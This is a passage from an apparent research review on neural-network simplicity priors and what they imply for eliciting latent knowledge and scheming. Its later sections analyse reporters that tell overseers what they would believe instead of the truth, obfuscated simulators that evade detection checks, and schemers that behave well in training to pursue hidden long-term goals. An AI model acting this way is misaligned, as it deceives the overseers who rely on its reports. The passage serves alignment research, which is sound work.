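People often describe all of these priors except the first as a preference for simple solutions, which hides the differences between them. Carlsmith separates three meanings of simplicity. One, rewriting simplicity, is the length of the program needed to reproduce the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language. Theorists often dismiss that dependence because switching languages adds at most a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that the constant is always small enough to ignore.

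Parameter simplicity measures how few parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this meaning because it doesn't require an arbitrary choice of language. It also provides a reason why training would favour simplicity, since any parameters that one computation doesn't need can improve performance elsewhere. Trivial simplicity just means a high prior probability.

The claim that training prefers simple solutions can become trivial when simplicity is defined by volume. If a researcher defines a solution's complexity as minus the logarithm of its volume, solutions with large volumes are simple in every architecture. Even white noise would count as simple in the architecture Teney and colleagues built, whose random networks produced something like it. Suppose the researcher then finds that human simulators have a larger volume than direct translators. Saying that training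 prefers human simulators "because they are simpler" would only repeat that measurement, and would give no reason to expect the same result from another architecture.

Carlsmith suspects that the coding theorem has a similar flaw when applied to networks, because any distribution over parameters gives short code words to whatever it makes likely. But the theorem measures program length in an ordinary language, so its claim is substantive as long as the network has a short description. Carlsmith finds the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity more informative.

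Parameter simplicity is also linked to volume. In the example from Buzaglo and colleagues, each weight can take 256 values, so each additional weight a function needs lowers its prior probability by up to eight bits. This link could have turned out to be false, because it depends on the remaining weights being free to vary without affecting the output.

### What the experiments rule out

The uniform prior is the easiest to reject, because random networks compute some functions repeatedly and trained networks generalise. It fits only extreme cases, such as an infinitely deep tanh network with large weights.

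No trained network can implement Solomonoff's prior exactly, because no computer can. *Solomonoff induction* gives a proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, so an ideal method would eventually learn to predict it, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

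Networks might still approximate the prior, and the experiments support half of that claim. Common functions have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions, such as parity, are not common. The experiments also relied on measures such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, so they can't show whether networks favour short programs when such a measure and program length disagree.

Limits on time and memory make the program-length prior computable. They also make it fit networks better, because a network does a fixed amount of computation on each input. A short program can compute the millionth digit of π, but a small network can't run it. The limits don't explain networks' bias against parity, though, since parity's program is short, fast and needs almost no memory.

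The speed prior is largely untested. The random networks in the sampling experiments performed the same operations whatever their weights were, so every function took the same time to compute. Running time could differ between functions if the number of steps a model takes can vary, for example when it writes out its reasoning before answering, but none of these experiments sampled such models.

A prior that favours small circuits has more support. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that common functions had small Boolean formulas, and the guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues favours functions that a small network can compute. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) defines a weighted sum of the sizes of the parameters in a ResNet (a network with residual connections) and proves that minimising it amounts to finding a nearly minimal circuit that fits the data.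 The result applies to functions that are hard to approximate, for which halving the permitted error can more than quadruple the size of the circuit.

"Nearly minimal" is far too loose a standard for comparing two reporters of similar size. Jacot guarantees a circuit only "within a power of 2 of being optimal", so if the smallest circuit had 1,000 gates, the guarantee would allow about a million. The size of a circuit also depends on which gates it may use. Parity of seven inputs needs six XOR gates or 24 NAND gates. But it is complex by the measure that Mingard's simplified network follows, which is the length of a list of input patterns joined by "or".

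The remaining candidate is volume under the architecture in question, which the sampling experiments measure directly. This prior has empirical content, because the claim that SGD follows volume can be tested and is sometimes false. For common architectures, volume tends to favour functions that compress well and need few parameters. But nobody has found a way to convert program length into volume, so an argument that one solution's program is 20 bits shorter than another's doesn't establish a 20-bit prior advantage.

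### Bushnaq's bound

In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) tries to connect program length and volume mathematically. He starts with a Bayesian learner that assigns equal prior probability to every program of a fixed length that runs within limits on time and memory. He shows that the learner's total loss over any number of examples is at most the loss of any program in the set plus the length in bits of that program's shortest version.

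An equal prior over programs of the same length favors simple functions, because more programs implement them. Suppose every program has 1,000 bits. If a function needs only the first 100, the other 900 can take any values, so 2^900 programs implement it. A function that needs 110 bits has 2^890 programs, about a thousandth as many. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, Bushnaq describes this as a way of approximating Solomonoff's prior without explicitly giving short programs more weight.

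His bound for neural networks replaces the count of programs with a volume. The learner starts with a uniform distribution over a box of parameter settings and predicts labels that are either 0 or 1. Let w* be any setting in the box. Then, over N examples,

expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε

C(w*, ε) = −log2 (share of the box that agrees with w* to within ε on every input)

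Here losses are totals in bits, and two settings agree to within ε if their log-probabilities for every label differ by at most ε. Bushnaq lets ε take any value. A smaller ε reduces the last term but shrinks the region of agreement, which increases C.

A Bayesian learner's probability for the whole list of labels is the average of the probabilities assigned by all the settings in the box. Counting the probability from every setting that disagrees with w* as zero can only lower this average. Each remaining setting gives the list at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times the probability from w*, and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

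For example, suppose C is 1,000 bits when ε is 0.001, and the learner sees a million examples. Its total loss is then at most 2,000 bits more than that of w*, or 0.002 bits per example. Unlike the main theorems of singular learning theory, Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, so it still holds if the learner sees only animals outdoors at first and later has to classify animals indoors.

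This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the learner receives the correct label after every prediction. Suppose two confident reporters agree on all the training data, and the prior favours the wrong one by 20 bits. In the first case where they differ, the learner follows the wrong reporter and loses about 20 bits, which the bound allows. The label then rules that reporter out. Without the label, the learner would keep making the same mistake. Developers won't have that label if they train a reporter on easy cases because nobody can label the hard ones.

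### Whether networks behave like programs

Bushnaq states two conjectures about how closely learning with networks resembles learning with programs. The first is that a learner using programs would do nearly as well as one using a network, but would also have to describe the network's architecture. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to whatever precision is needed.

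The second conjecture is the converse, that a learner that uses a network would do nearly as well as one that uses programs, except that it would also need to set up a simulated computer in the network's weights. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would matter hardly more than changing programming languages, and arguments about short programs would apply to networks with little change.

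Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and most such families can't simulate a general computer. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can. He first expected this ability to be enough for the conjecture to hold, but has not managed to prove it even for these transformers.

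The leftover parameters cause the difficulty. A computer never reads the leftover bits of a program, but a transformer's leftover weights still feed numbers into its calculations, so the simulated computer has to work whatever those numbers are. Bushnaq's attempts at a proof multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one.

Even a modest factor could change which solution is more probable. With a factor of 1.5, a function whose shortest program has 1,000 bits would be guaranteed a prior of only about 2^(−1,500). A rival with a 1,100-bit shortest program could have a prior as high as about 2^(−1,100) without violating the coding theorem. The rival could then be 2^400 times as probable, despite its longer program.

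Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a closer match to program length, but for the best network instead of a typical one. He considers a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, stores its weights with fixed precision and can run any program. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, he proves that the smallest possible total size of the weights, in units of the smallest non-zero weight, approaches

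K ÷ log2 K

as K grows. For a million-bit program this is about 50,000 units. It is less than a million because the position of each non-zero weight in a large matrix also stores information. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and the result suggests that the best solution under a suitable penalty on weight size would have nearly the shortest possible description.

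But Musat does not show that training would find that solution or that random networks favour it. He also looked at ever larger networks with independent random weights. Depending on the distribution of the weights, either almost no networks have small weights or almost all never produce any output. He leaves open whether the first kind of distribution could still give a sensible prior over programs. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) designed an objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

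These results bear on a dispute about whether Solomonoff-style arguments apply to deep learning. Critics point out that training adjusts the parameters of a single arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, and never searches over programs or circuits of different sizes. They conclude that priors based on program length, speed or circuit size are irrelevant, and that predictions about trained networks should come from studying trained networks. Defenders reply that they can easily restate their arguments for algorithms of a fixed size.

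The defenders are right that a fixed size doesn't remove a preference for simplicity. Bushnaq's programs are all 1,000 bits long, and the student networks of Buzaglo and colleagues all have the same number of weights, yet both favour functions that leave most of the available capacity unused. But restating an argument this way works only if the unused capacity does no harm, which depends on the architecture. In the matrix products that Alexander and colleagues studied, extra width made random solutions useless. The critics' case is strongest against the speed prior, since an ordinary network takes as long to compute a constant as to compute its most difficult function.

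### Deep learning as program synthesis

A looser hypothesis is that networks learn something like programs without following any exact prior on program length. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of small pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. His most direct evidence comes from research into the internal workings of trained networks. Image networks combine edge detectors into shape detectors, and shape detectors into object detectors. The cyclic algorithm that networks learn for modular addition is another example.

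In the comments, a reader named Artemy objected that all networks with the same architecture already have the same description length, namely the number of parameters times the bits in each. Artemy suggested that Furman must mean simple functions, since any two programs that compute the same function generalise in the same way. Furman replied that there is a level between the parameters and the function, which he calls the effective program. He compares a network to a chip with a generic grid of logic components. Every configuration of the chip takes the same number of bits, but one may set up a small circuit and another a large one. Two networks that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training, because SGD acts on the parameters, not the function.

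This answers the objection only if someone can define an effective program, which Furman acknowledges isn't easy. A program changes in discrete steps, whereas a network's parameters can change gradually from one algorithm to another. He hopes that singular learning theory will provide a definition in which dead neurons and other redundancies determine the effective program's size.

Other objections concern SGD. Cryptographers use short programs called pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A Bayesian learner could find such a function, because a large enough network can contain the program, but SGD can't find it in reasonable time unless the cryptography is broken. Furman accepts this and also accepts that SGD has trouble learning parities.

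Suppose the correct label is the parity of k out of 100 binary inputs, and the learner doesn't know which ones. Specifying which three inputs matter takes about 17 bits, and specifying which six takes about 30, so a Bayesian learner could identify the rule from a few dozen random examples in either case. According to a comment on Furman's post, a simple network trained by gradient descent takes close to n^k steps, where n is the number of inputs. That would be about a million steps for three inputs and a trillion for six, so a rule whose description is only 13 bits longer would take about a million times as many steps to learn.

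The comment also describes a task that combines the answers to k simple image questions by parity. Training stopped making progress at about k = 4. When the network also received the answers to the separate questions, it could learn the task up to k = 20. So whether SGD finds a short program can depend on whether part of the program already improves the loss. Noise may make learning harder still. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers preferred simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn. The paper's own results on noise were consistent with this.

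Architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) both affect how well networks generalise. These choices should matter less if networks had a universal preference for short programs, so their effects are another problem for that view. Artemy suggested that the choice of programming language might matter more when data are scarce, because the fixed length of a program that translates between languages is then large compared with the evidence. If so, different architectures amount to different programming languages, and a claim that one solution has a shorter program than another needs to specify the language.

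### Agreement on training inputs and on all inputs

The LLC and the volume of low loss ignore parameter changes that affect only inputs unlike the training data. Under Bushnaq's C, a change is harmless only if the network's answers stay nearly the same on every possible input. C also depends on the largest disagreement with the original network instead of the average disagreement with the correct labels.

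For example, when the networks with seven binary inputs are trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, the region with no training errors contains up to 2^64 functions. The region's total volume doesn't determine how it is divided among them. The odds between any two functions depend on their separate volumes, and finding those requires checking the outputs on all 128 inputs.

Two solutions can have the same LLC but different volumes, even when a researcher measures the LLC around each solution separately. Suppose a network has a parameter s that affects only inputs unlike the training data and is initialised uniformly between −1 and 1. On those inputs, the network behaves like solution A if s is below 0.9 and like solution B otherwise. Changing s never changes the training loss, so the two solutions have the same LLC. But A occupies 95% of the volume and B 5%, which favours A by 19 to 1,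 or about 4.2 bits.

SGD would never move s, because the gradient with respect to s is always zero. About one training run in 20 would therefore end with solution B. With weight decay, s would shrink towards zero, and every long enough run would end with A. In either case, a developer looking at the training loss and the LLC would see no difference between A and B.

Measurements on training inputs can still help distinguish two solutions that reach the same answers by different computations, as in the experiments with bracket rules and poisoned networks. But the difference may not be measurable, and it won't be if the solutions differ only in a part of the network that the training inputs never activate.

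Measuring agreement on all inputs requires suitable inputs but not correct labels, because the original network provides the answers for comparison. For the SmartVault, someone would have to produce footage and predictor states for thefts that fool the camera, even if nobody could label them. Bushnaq allows researchers to leave out inputs they are confident will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. Even then, testing a sample can't prove that two networks agree on every remaining input. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by averaging the disagreement over a chosen set of inputs, but an average can hide a large disagreement on a rare input.

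Bushnaq asks whether, as ε shrinks, C grows in the same way as the logarithm of the low-loss volume, but with its own coefficient. If it does, the noisy sampling that researchers use to estimate the LLC might also estimate this second coefficient. The coefficient would measure the complexity of a network's behaviour beyond its training data, but he leaves both questions open.

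## What the measurements imply for translator and simulator reporters

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in cases that people could not label, so measurements on training inputs may fail to separate them. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on the reporter's answers has the same weakness.

### The impossibility theorem

They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's answer, and one is its reward. An evaluator rewards an answer that matches its own best guess, which can depend only on what the evaluator observes. An agent is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable.

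The theorem assumes that the evaluator's best guesses are right throughout training but wrong on some other distribution of cases. Like the paper's general lemma about goals, it also assumes indifference, which means that the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator is a person, this agent is a human simulator.

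The idea of the proof can be illustrated with a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty while an engineer checks the labels. The model's goal could be to give the right label or to give the label the engineer would give. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, both goals lead to the same labels. A model that perfectly pursues the second goal therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. If a program later contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, this model labels the program correct.

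More careful checking during training would not help, because the theorem already assumes perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when the agent has no unfamiliar concepts to translate.

The paper's abstract says the result covers every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but a method can score only behaviour and still favour one solution, as happened in Wang and Murfet's bracket experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's popular account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an AI trained on error-free answers chooses for "inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip[s] a coin". Those reasons are the prior and the route that SGD takes, and they could make one choice much more likely than the other.

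### Description length

Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty for complexity, such as weight decay. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions. A translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each concept, which seems much simpler.

Their counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the translator may have to grow too. For example, if the predictor models the world in terms of fundamental fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules and then to solid objects.

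Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes a million bits to describe and the translator takes 10,000 bits for each such layer of abstraction.

| Layers of abstraction | Translator | Simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator, by 800,000 bits |
| 99 | 990,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator, by 10,000 bits |
| 100 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
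| 101 | 1,010,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator, by 10,000 bits |

If each extra bit halves the prior, the odds one layer to either side of the crossover are 2^10,000 to one in favor of the shorter reporter. A learner with this prior would almost always strongly favor one reporter, but a developer might well be unsure which, because near the crossover a 1% error in estimating either reporter's length reverses the prediction.

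Christiano and colleagues also suggest training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds might need 500 bits per layer. If the simulator still needs its full model of human reasoning, the crossover moves from 100 layers to 2,000. This helps the translator a great deal, but the simulator would still take fewer bits in networks deeper than that.

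They grant that physics can't supply an endless series of layers, but argue that existing networks already look complicated enough inside for translation to be complex. To make the argument precise, they use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a certain speed. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict the objects' behavior grow more slowly. An irregular pattern of a million cells could take about a million bits to store, even if one sentence describes how it moves.

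One hope is that a translator can't be much more complex than the predictor. If the predictor represents only the facts it uses to make predictions, then reading those facts out should take no more than the predictor's complexity plus some for the human concepts. Even if this is true, a complexity penalty could still favor the simulator. A translator with 0.1% of the complexity of a trillion-bit predictor would need a billion bits, a thousand times as many as the simulator in the example.

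### Computation time

A penalty on computation time seems more promising, since the simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question, while the translator may only need to look up the answer. But the lookup can also take longer as the predictor grows. Suppose exact inference in the human model takes 10^12 steps, and the translator has to read a tenth of the predictor's variables at one step each. With 10^11 variables, the translator is 100 times faster than the simulator. With 10^13 they are equally fast, and with 10^15 the translator is 100 times slower.

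This comparison is unfair to the translator because exact inference in a realistic human model is impossible. For example, a viewer who sees an encrypted message can't work out what it says. A real simulator would have to make the best guesses it could in the time available, and more time would improve them. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. If the simulator needed 10^14 steps to match the translator's accuracy, the crossover in the example would move from 10^13 variables to 10^15. If the required accuracy kept rising with the size of the predictor, there might be no crossover.

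Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may not require such difficult inference. Developers can only use questions that people answer confidently, and a modest amount of human-style reasoning may be enough for those. Both reporters might fail on a very hard problem, such as the encrypted message, so it would favour neither. The developers would need questions that are hard for the simulator, easy for the translator, and possible to label. Translation would also have to save more time than any other improvement to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more hopeful than the others they had considered, because they couldn't rule out such a dataset.

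The result also depends on how developers measure time. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers a penalty on a circuit's depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Combining 10^12 values in pairs takes about 10^12 operations but only 40 consecutive steps, because many pairs can be combined at once. A translator that scans an enormous predictor could therefore need many operations but few consecutive steps. According to the post, the simulator could still be favored unless developers adjust the penalty very carefully, because its description length also matters.

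Another version of the idea penalises a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. A predictor might compute that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The translator could answer at that point, while the simulator would have to wait for the predicted footage. But a robber might tamper with the camera undetectably before deciding whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although its fate is still open. A reporter that answers as soon as the predictor has computed either the truth or what people will believe would finish sooner than an honest one, and it would report that the diamond is safe.

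Developers would have to add any of these penalties on purpose, because a reporter with a fixed architecture takes the same time to run whatever it computes.

### The circuit distillation prior

A translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world, so it would produce nonsense if paired with a predictor that represented the world differently. A simulator only needs the footage and the actions, so it would work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalising reporters that work with many predictors. They also found that a simulator could avoid this penalty by checking whether the predictor is the expected one and answering nonsense if it isn't, so that it too works with only one predictor. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, which may be true of a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same laws.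 The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also mentions this way around the penalty.

The circuit distillation prior is a later attempt to repair this penalty. It measures size in logic gates, and each additional gate halves the prior. It also requires the reporter's answers to be consistent across different situations. Up to a constant, and under some simplifying assumptions, the cost it gives a reporter is

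cost = gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor that the reporter works with

The translator does almost none of the work of finding the answers, so the predictor has to contain them all, in the form that the translator expects. The smallest predictor it works with is thus roughly the full one. The simulator needs only the part of the predictor that models people, if it uses the predictor's human model at all. The translator has the lower cost when

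gates in translator < gates in simulator + gates in the rest of the predictor

where "the rest" means everything except the human model. Without the correction, the translator would need fewer gates than the simulator alone.

For example, suppose the simulator has 2 million gates, the translator 6 million, and the rest of the predictor 5 million. An ordinary circuit prior favours the simulator by 4 million gates. The corrected prior favours the translator by 1 million, since 6 million is less than 2 million plus 5 million. If the translator needed 8 million gates, however, even the corrected prior would favour the simulator.

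Checking the predictor no longer helps the simulator. Each predictor gate that the simulator compares with a stored copy adds one gate to the simulator and one to the smallest predictor it works with. These effects cancel, and the simulator still needs more gates for the rest of the checking machinery. Checking would help only if a test could identify the predictor using fewer gates than the part it tested. The proposal's supporters think such a test would be hard to construct but can't rule it out. They calculate that even with such a test, the translator would still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

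The proposal improves the translator's odds in theory, but developers would have to impose the prior it describes. Searching for the smallest compatible predictor would itself be a difficult training problem. Ordinary training is not a good enough substitute, because Jacot's guarantee about small circuits is far too loose to distinguish a reporter of 6 million gates from one of 7 million.

### When the predictor already models people

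The arguments so far mostly count the need for a complete model of human reasoning against the simulator. A network that predicts camera footage might have little need to model human reasoning, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, where the next word often depends on both what the writer believes and what is true. If the language model represents both, a reporter only has to find the representation it needs.

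The relevant quantity is then the length of the reporter's description *given the predictor*. If the predictor's internal state has a million places where an answer could be stored, specifying one takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. The simulator's description shrinks from a million bits to about 20, and the translator's also shrinks to about 20 if the predictor stores the truth in a similarly convenient form.

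Small differences in how the predictor stores information now matter. If it stored what people believe in 16 places and the truth in one, the simulator would gain a factor of 16, or four bits, over the translator. Signal strength could matter too. If one stored value varies twice as much as another, a reporter needs only half the weight to produce the same output from it, which reduces a penalty on squared weights to a quarter.

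There may also be many simulators, since a reporter could fit correct labels by repeating what an engineer, a detective or a careful viewer would believe. But specifying which kind of person to simulate takes extra bits, which lowers each simulator's prior and roughly cancels the gain from having more of them. The total prior on simulators therefore stays about the same.

The predictor represents people's beliefs in human terms, because it uses them to predict what people will write. It might not represent its own knowledge of the world that way. If it predicts the diamond's movements using concepts that people lack, the simulator can read its answer directly from the predictor, but the translator still has to construct one. Using a language model as the predictor could therefore remove most of the simulator's work and leave much of the translator's. How much work remains for the translator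 depends on how closely the model's concepts resemble ours.

Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of sharing almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. They focused on simulators that build their own human model because stopping a reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from learning a new one. That focus makes sense when looking for a method that works in the worst case, but the large difference between a million bits and 20 bits matters when estimating which reporter will appear in practice.

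Developers might try to detect a simulator by checking whether the reporter helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. The Alignment Research Center objects that training could select an obfuscated simulator, whose human model is so scrambled that it helps little with those tasks. Unscrambling that model could be harder than learning one from scratch, so a reporter that failed the check could still be a simulator.

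### How much label errors matter

Everything so far assumes that the two reporters have the same loss. If people make mistakes that a model can predict, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator by reproducing them. In a second theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove for this case that every optimal agent is dishonest if its best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth anywhere in training. The theorem needs further technical assumptions, including that the agent's answer doesn't affect the world it describes. It doesn't depend on indifference, because the reward here favours the simulator.

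Random slips don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict when a tired labeller will press the wrong key. The dangerous mistakes are those that follow a pattern, such as always overlooking a certain kind of fake diamond.

The log-odds formula gives the size of the advantage. Consider a million yes-or-no labels and a simulator that predicts every mistake with near certainty. The translator can't predict them, so the best it can do is lower its confidence to match the overall error rate. With an error rate e, its extra loss per label is

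−e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e) bits

The last column below applies this to the earlier example, in which the simulator took a million bits and the translator took 10,000 bits per layer, so the two were equal at 100 layers.

| Predictable errors in a million labels | Simulator's advantage in total loss | Layers at which the reporters now tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 100 |
| 1 | 21 bits | 100 |
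| 1,000 | 11,400 bits | 99 |
| 10,000 | 80,800 bits | 92 |
| 100,000 | 469,000 bits | 53 |

If the translator starts with an advantage of hundreds of thousands of bits, it can still be chosen when several per cent of the labels are wrong. Label errors matter most when the predictor is a language model, which is also the case where the simulator needs the fewest bits. If both reporters then need about 20 bits, one predictable error in a million labels could be enough to reverse the choice.

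A network could avoid the extra loss by memorising the wrong labels and translating honestly everywhere else. But identifying one wrong label among a million takes about 20 bits, nearly the same as the loss it avoids, so the penalty mostly moves from the likelihood to the prior.

The table describes what a Bayesian learner would do. SGD might not respond to an advantage as small as 21 bits in a million labels, in which case it would penalize the translator less than a Bayesian learner would.

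Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative, or use another AI to point out how a confident judgement might be wrong. They could also look for the few training examples that most influence the reporter's answers in doubtful cases, and discard or recheck them. Christiano and colleagues think error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They also expect any training method that robustly favours the translator on perfect data to tolerate some errors.

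Labels can also help the translator. In one of their proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watchers gets these cases wrong, so each one counts against it, just as a label error counts against the translator. But a better simulator could work out what a very thorough observer would conclude and match the operator's labels without translating anything. It would fail later on tricks that no person understands. Correct labels can also hurt the translator if the predictor is mistaken, because the translator reports the predictor's mistake.

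### Which way each prior leans

The candidate priors don't agree on a winner, and most of them can favour either reporter depending on the predictor:

| Prior | Reporter it favours when both fit the labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | Neither |
| Program length | The simulator if the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts; roughly even if it stores both answers in a convenient form |
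| Program length with limits | The same, except that it excludes any reporter that exceeds the limits on time or memory |
| Running time | The translator if the training questions need difficult inference that the predictor has already done; otherwise the simulator may win for large predictors |
| Circuit size | Often the simulator for large predictors; the distillation version gives the translator a head start |
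| Volume | Unknown without measuring a particular predictor and reporter |

Volume has the most experimental support as a guide to what networks learn, so the last row matters most, and the measurements offer some hints about it. The preference for functions that need few precisely set parameters helps whichever reporter can read its answer directly. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a translator detects the diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's variables are equal. If each variable is 0 or 1, a reporter that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't perform this test. The same reporter could easily read what a viewer would believe if the predictor stored that in a single variable.

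This makes the simulator more likely when the truth is spread across the predictor and the viewer's belief is not, and the translator more likely in the opposite case. Neither description length nor the size of the predictor determines which case training produces.

The missing quantity is the relative volume of the two reporters for a given predictor, meaning the share of the reporter's parameter settings that translate divided by the share that simulate. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate it, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't require it. The LLC wouldn't provide it either, since it doesn't depend on how the reporters behave on the hard cases.

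For a small reporter, Guess and Check could estimate the ratio directly. Researchers would first train a predictor in a world where they know the truth, such as the Game of Life, and freeze it. They would then generate random reporters and keep those that answer a set of easy questions correctly. If the random answers were like independent coin flips, about one reporter in 33,000 would get 15 yes-or-no questions right, so a modest computer could collect thousands of them. Testing these reporters on cases that fool the simulated humans would show how many were translators, how many were simulators, and how many were neither, a possibility that a direct comparison of the two reporters leaves out.

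## What the measurements imply for aligned models and schemers

An aligned model and a schemer may differ less than the two reporters, which extract different information from the same predictor. Both models need to understand the world, the training process and the developers' wishes, and to plan well enough to earn high reward. They might differ only in the goal that the planning serves. Two arguments that training favours schemers start from this picture.

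### Many goals, or a simple one

Carlsmith explains the counting argument with a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. An aligned model has to want gold coins within the training episode, and a model that values reward for its own sake can have only that goal. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and expects good behaviour in training to help it get them. Many more goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than through alignment, so SGD should usually produce a schemer unless something in training favours the other kinds of model.

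He also cites Mark Xu's version, in which a powerful model pursues many things at once, nearly all of them as steps towards something else. So if we know only that a model pursues some objective, that objective is probably a means to another end.

Carlsmith relies on a weaker version of the argument, which he calls hazy. He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability until someone gives a good reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this reasoning is informal and unprincipled. He doesn't accept the strict version, which requires SGD to be equally likely to pick any individual model that scores well.

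The simplicity argument comes from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands what the developers want can do well. He then divides the model into three parts:

description length = world model + planner + goal

Every successful model needs much the same world model and planner, so models differ in length only in the part that specifies the goal. Hubinger compares three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he is devoted to the text, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell. A model like Jesus has the developers' whole goal written into it. A model like Luther has a pointer, such as "whatever these people want", and uses its world model to work out the rest. A model like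 Pascal is a schemer and can have any long-term goal.

If the developers' goal becomes more complicated, a model that contains the goal needs a longer description. So does a model that points to the goal, because its pointer has to pick out the right thing in every test. The schemer's goal can stay as simple as "more paperclips", since its planner works out what the developers want while the model runs. Once the developers' goal is complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest description of the three.

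### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose, who also worked on the volume estimates, and Quintin Pope argue that this kind of reasoning leads to a false prediction about overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that overfits can give almost any answer to new inputs, while one that generalises has to give fairly specific answers. By this reasoning, SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits, but trained networks usually generalise.

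Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^(430 million) functions fit the training examples. Only about one in 10^(185 million) of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, because a random answer has a one in 19,999 chance of being right. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise, even though the experiments with poisoned networks demonstrate that they could have represented functions that fit the training examples and fail on other problems.

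Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. For example, a die lands on each face equally often, but its resting angles aren't all equally likely, because it almost never balances on a corner.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a random chord across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is:

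- 1/3 if both endpoints are random points on the circumference;
- 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles, at a random point along it;
- 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

Each method uses a uniform distribution over a different quantity, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. A critic in the comments objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling AI systems. The post's author replied that this is only another counting argument, this time about ways of sampling.

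Researchers know how the sampling of neural networks works, because developers draw the initial parameters from a known distribution and then run SGD. The experiments with random networks measured the first step and showed that functions are not equally likely, so the strict counting argument fails if it counts functions.

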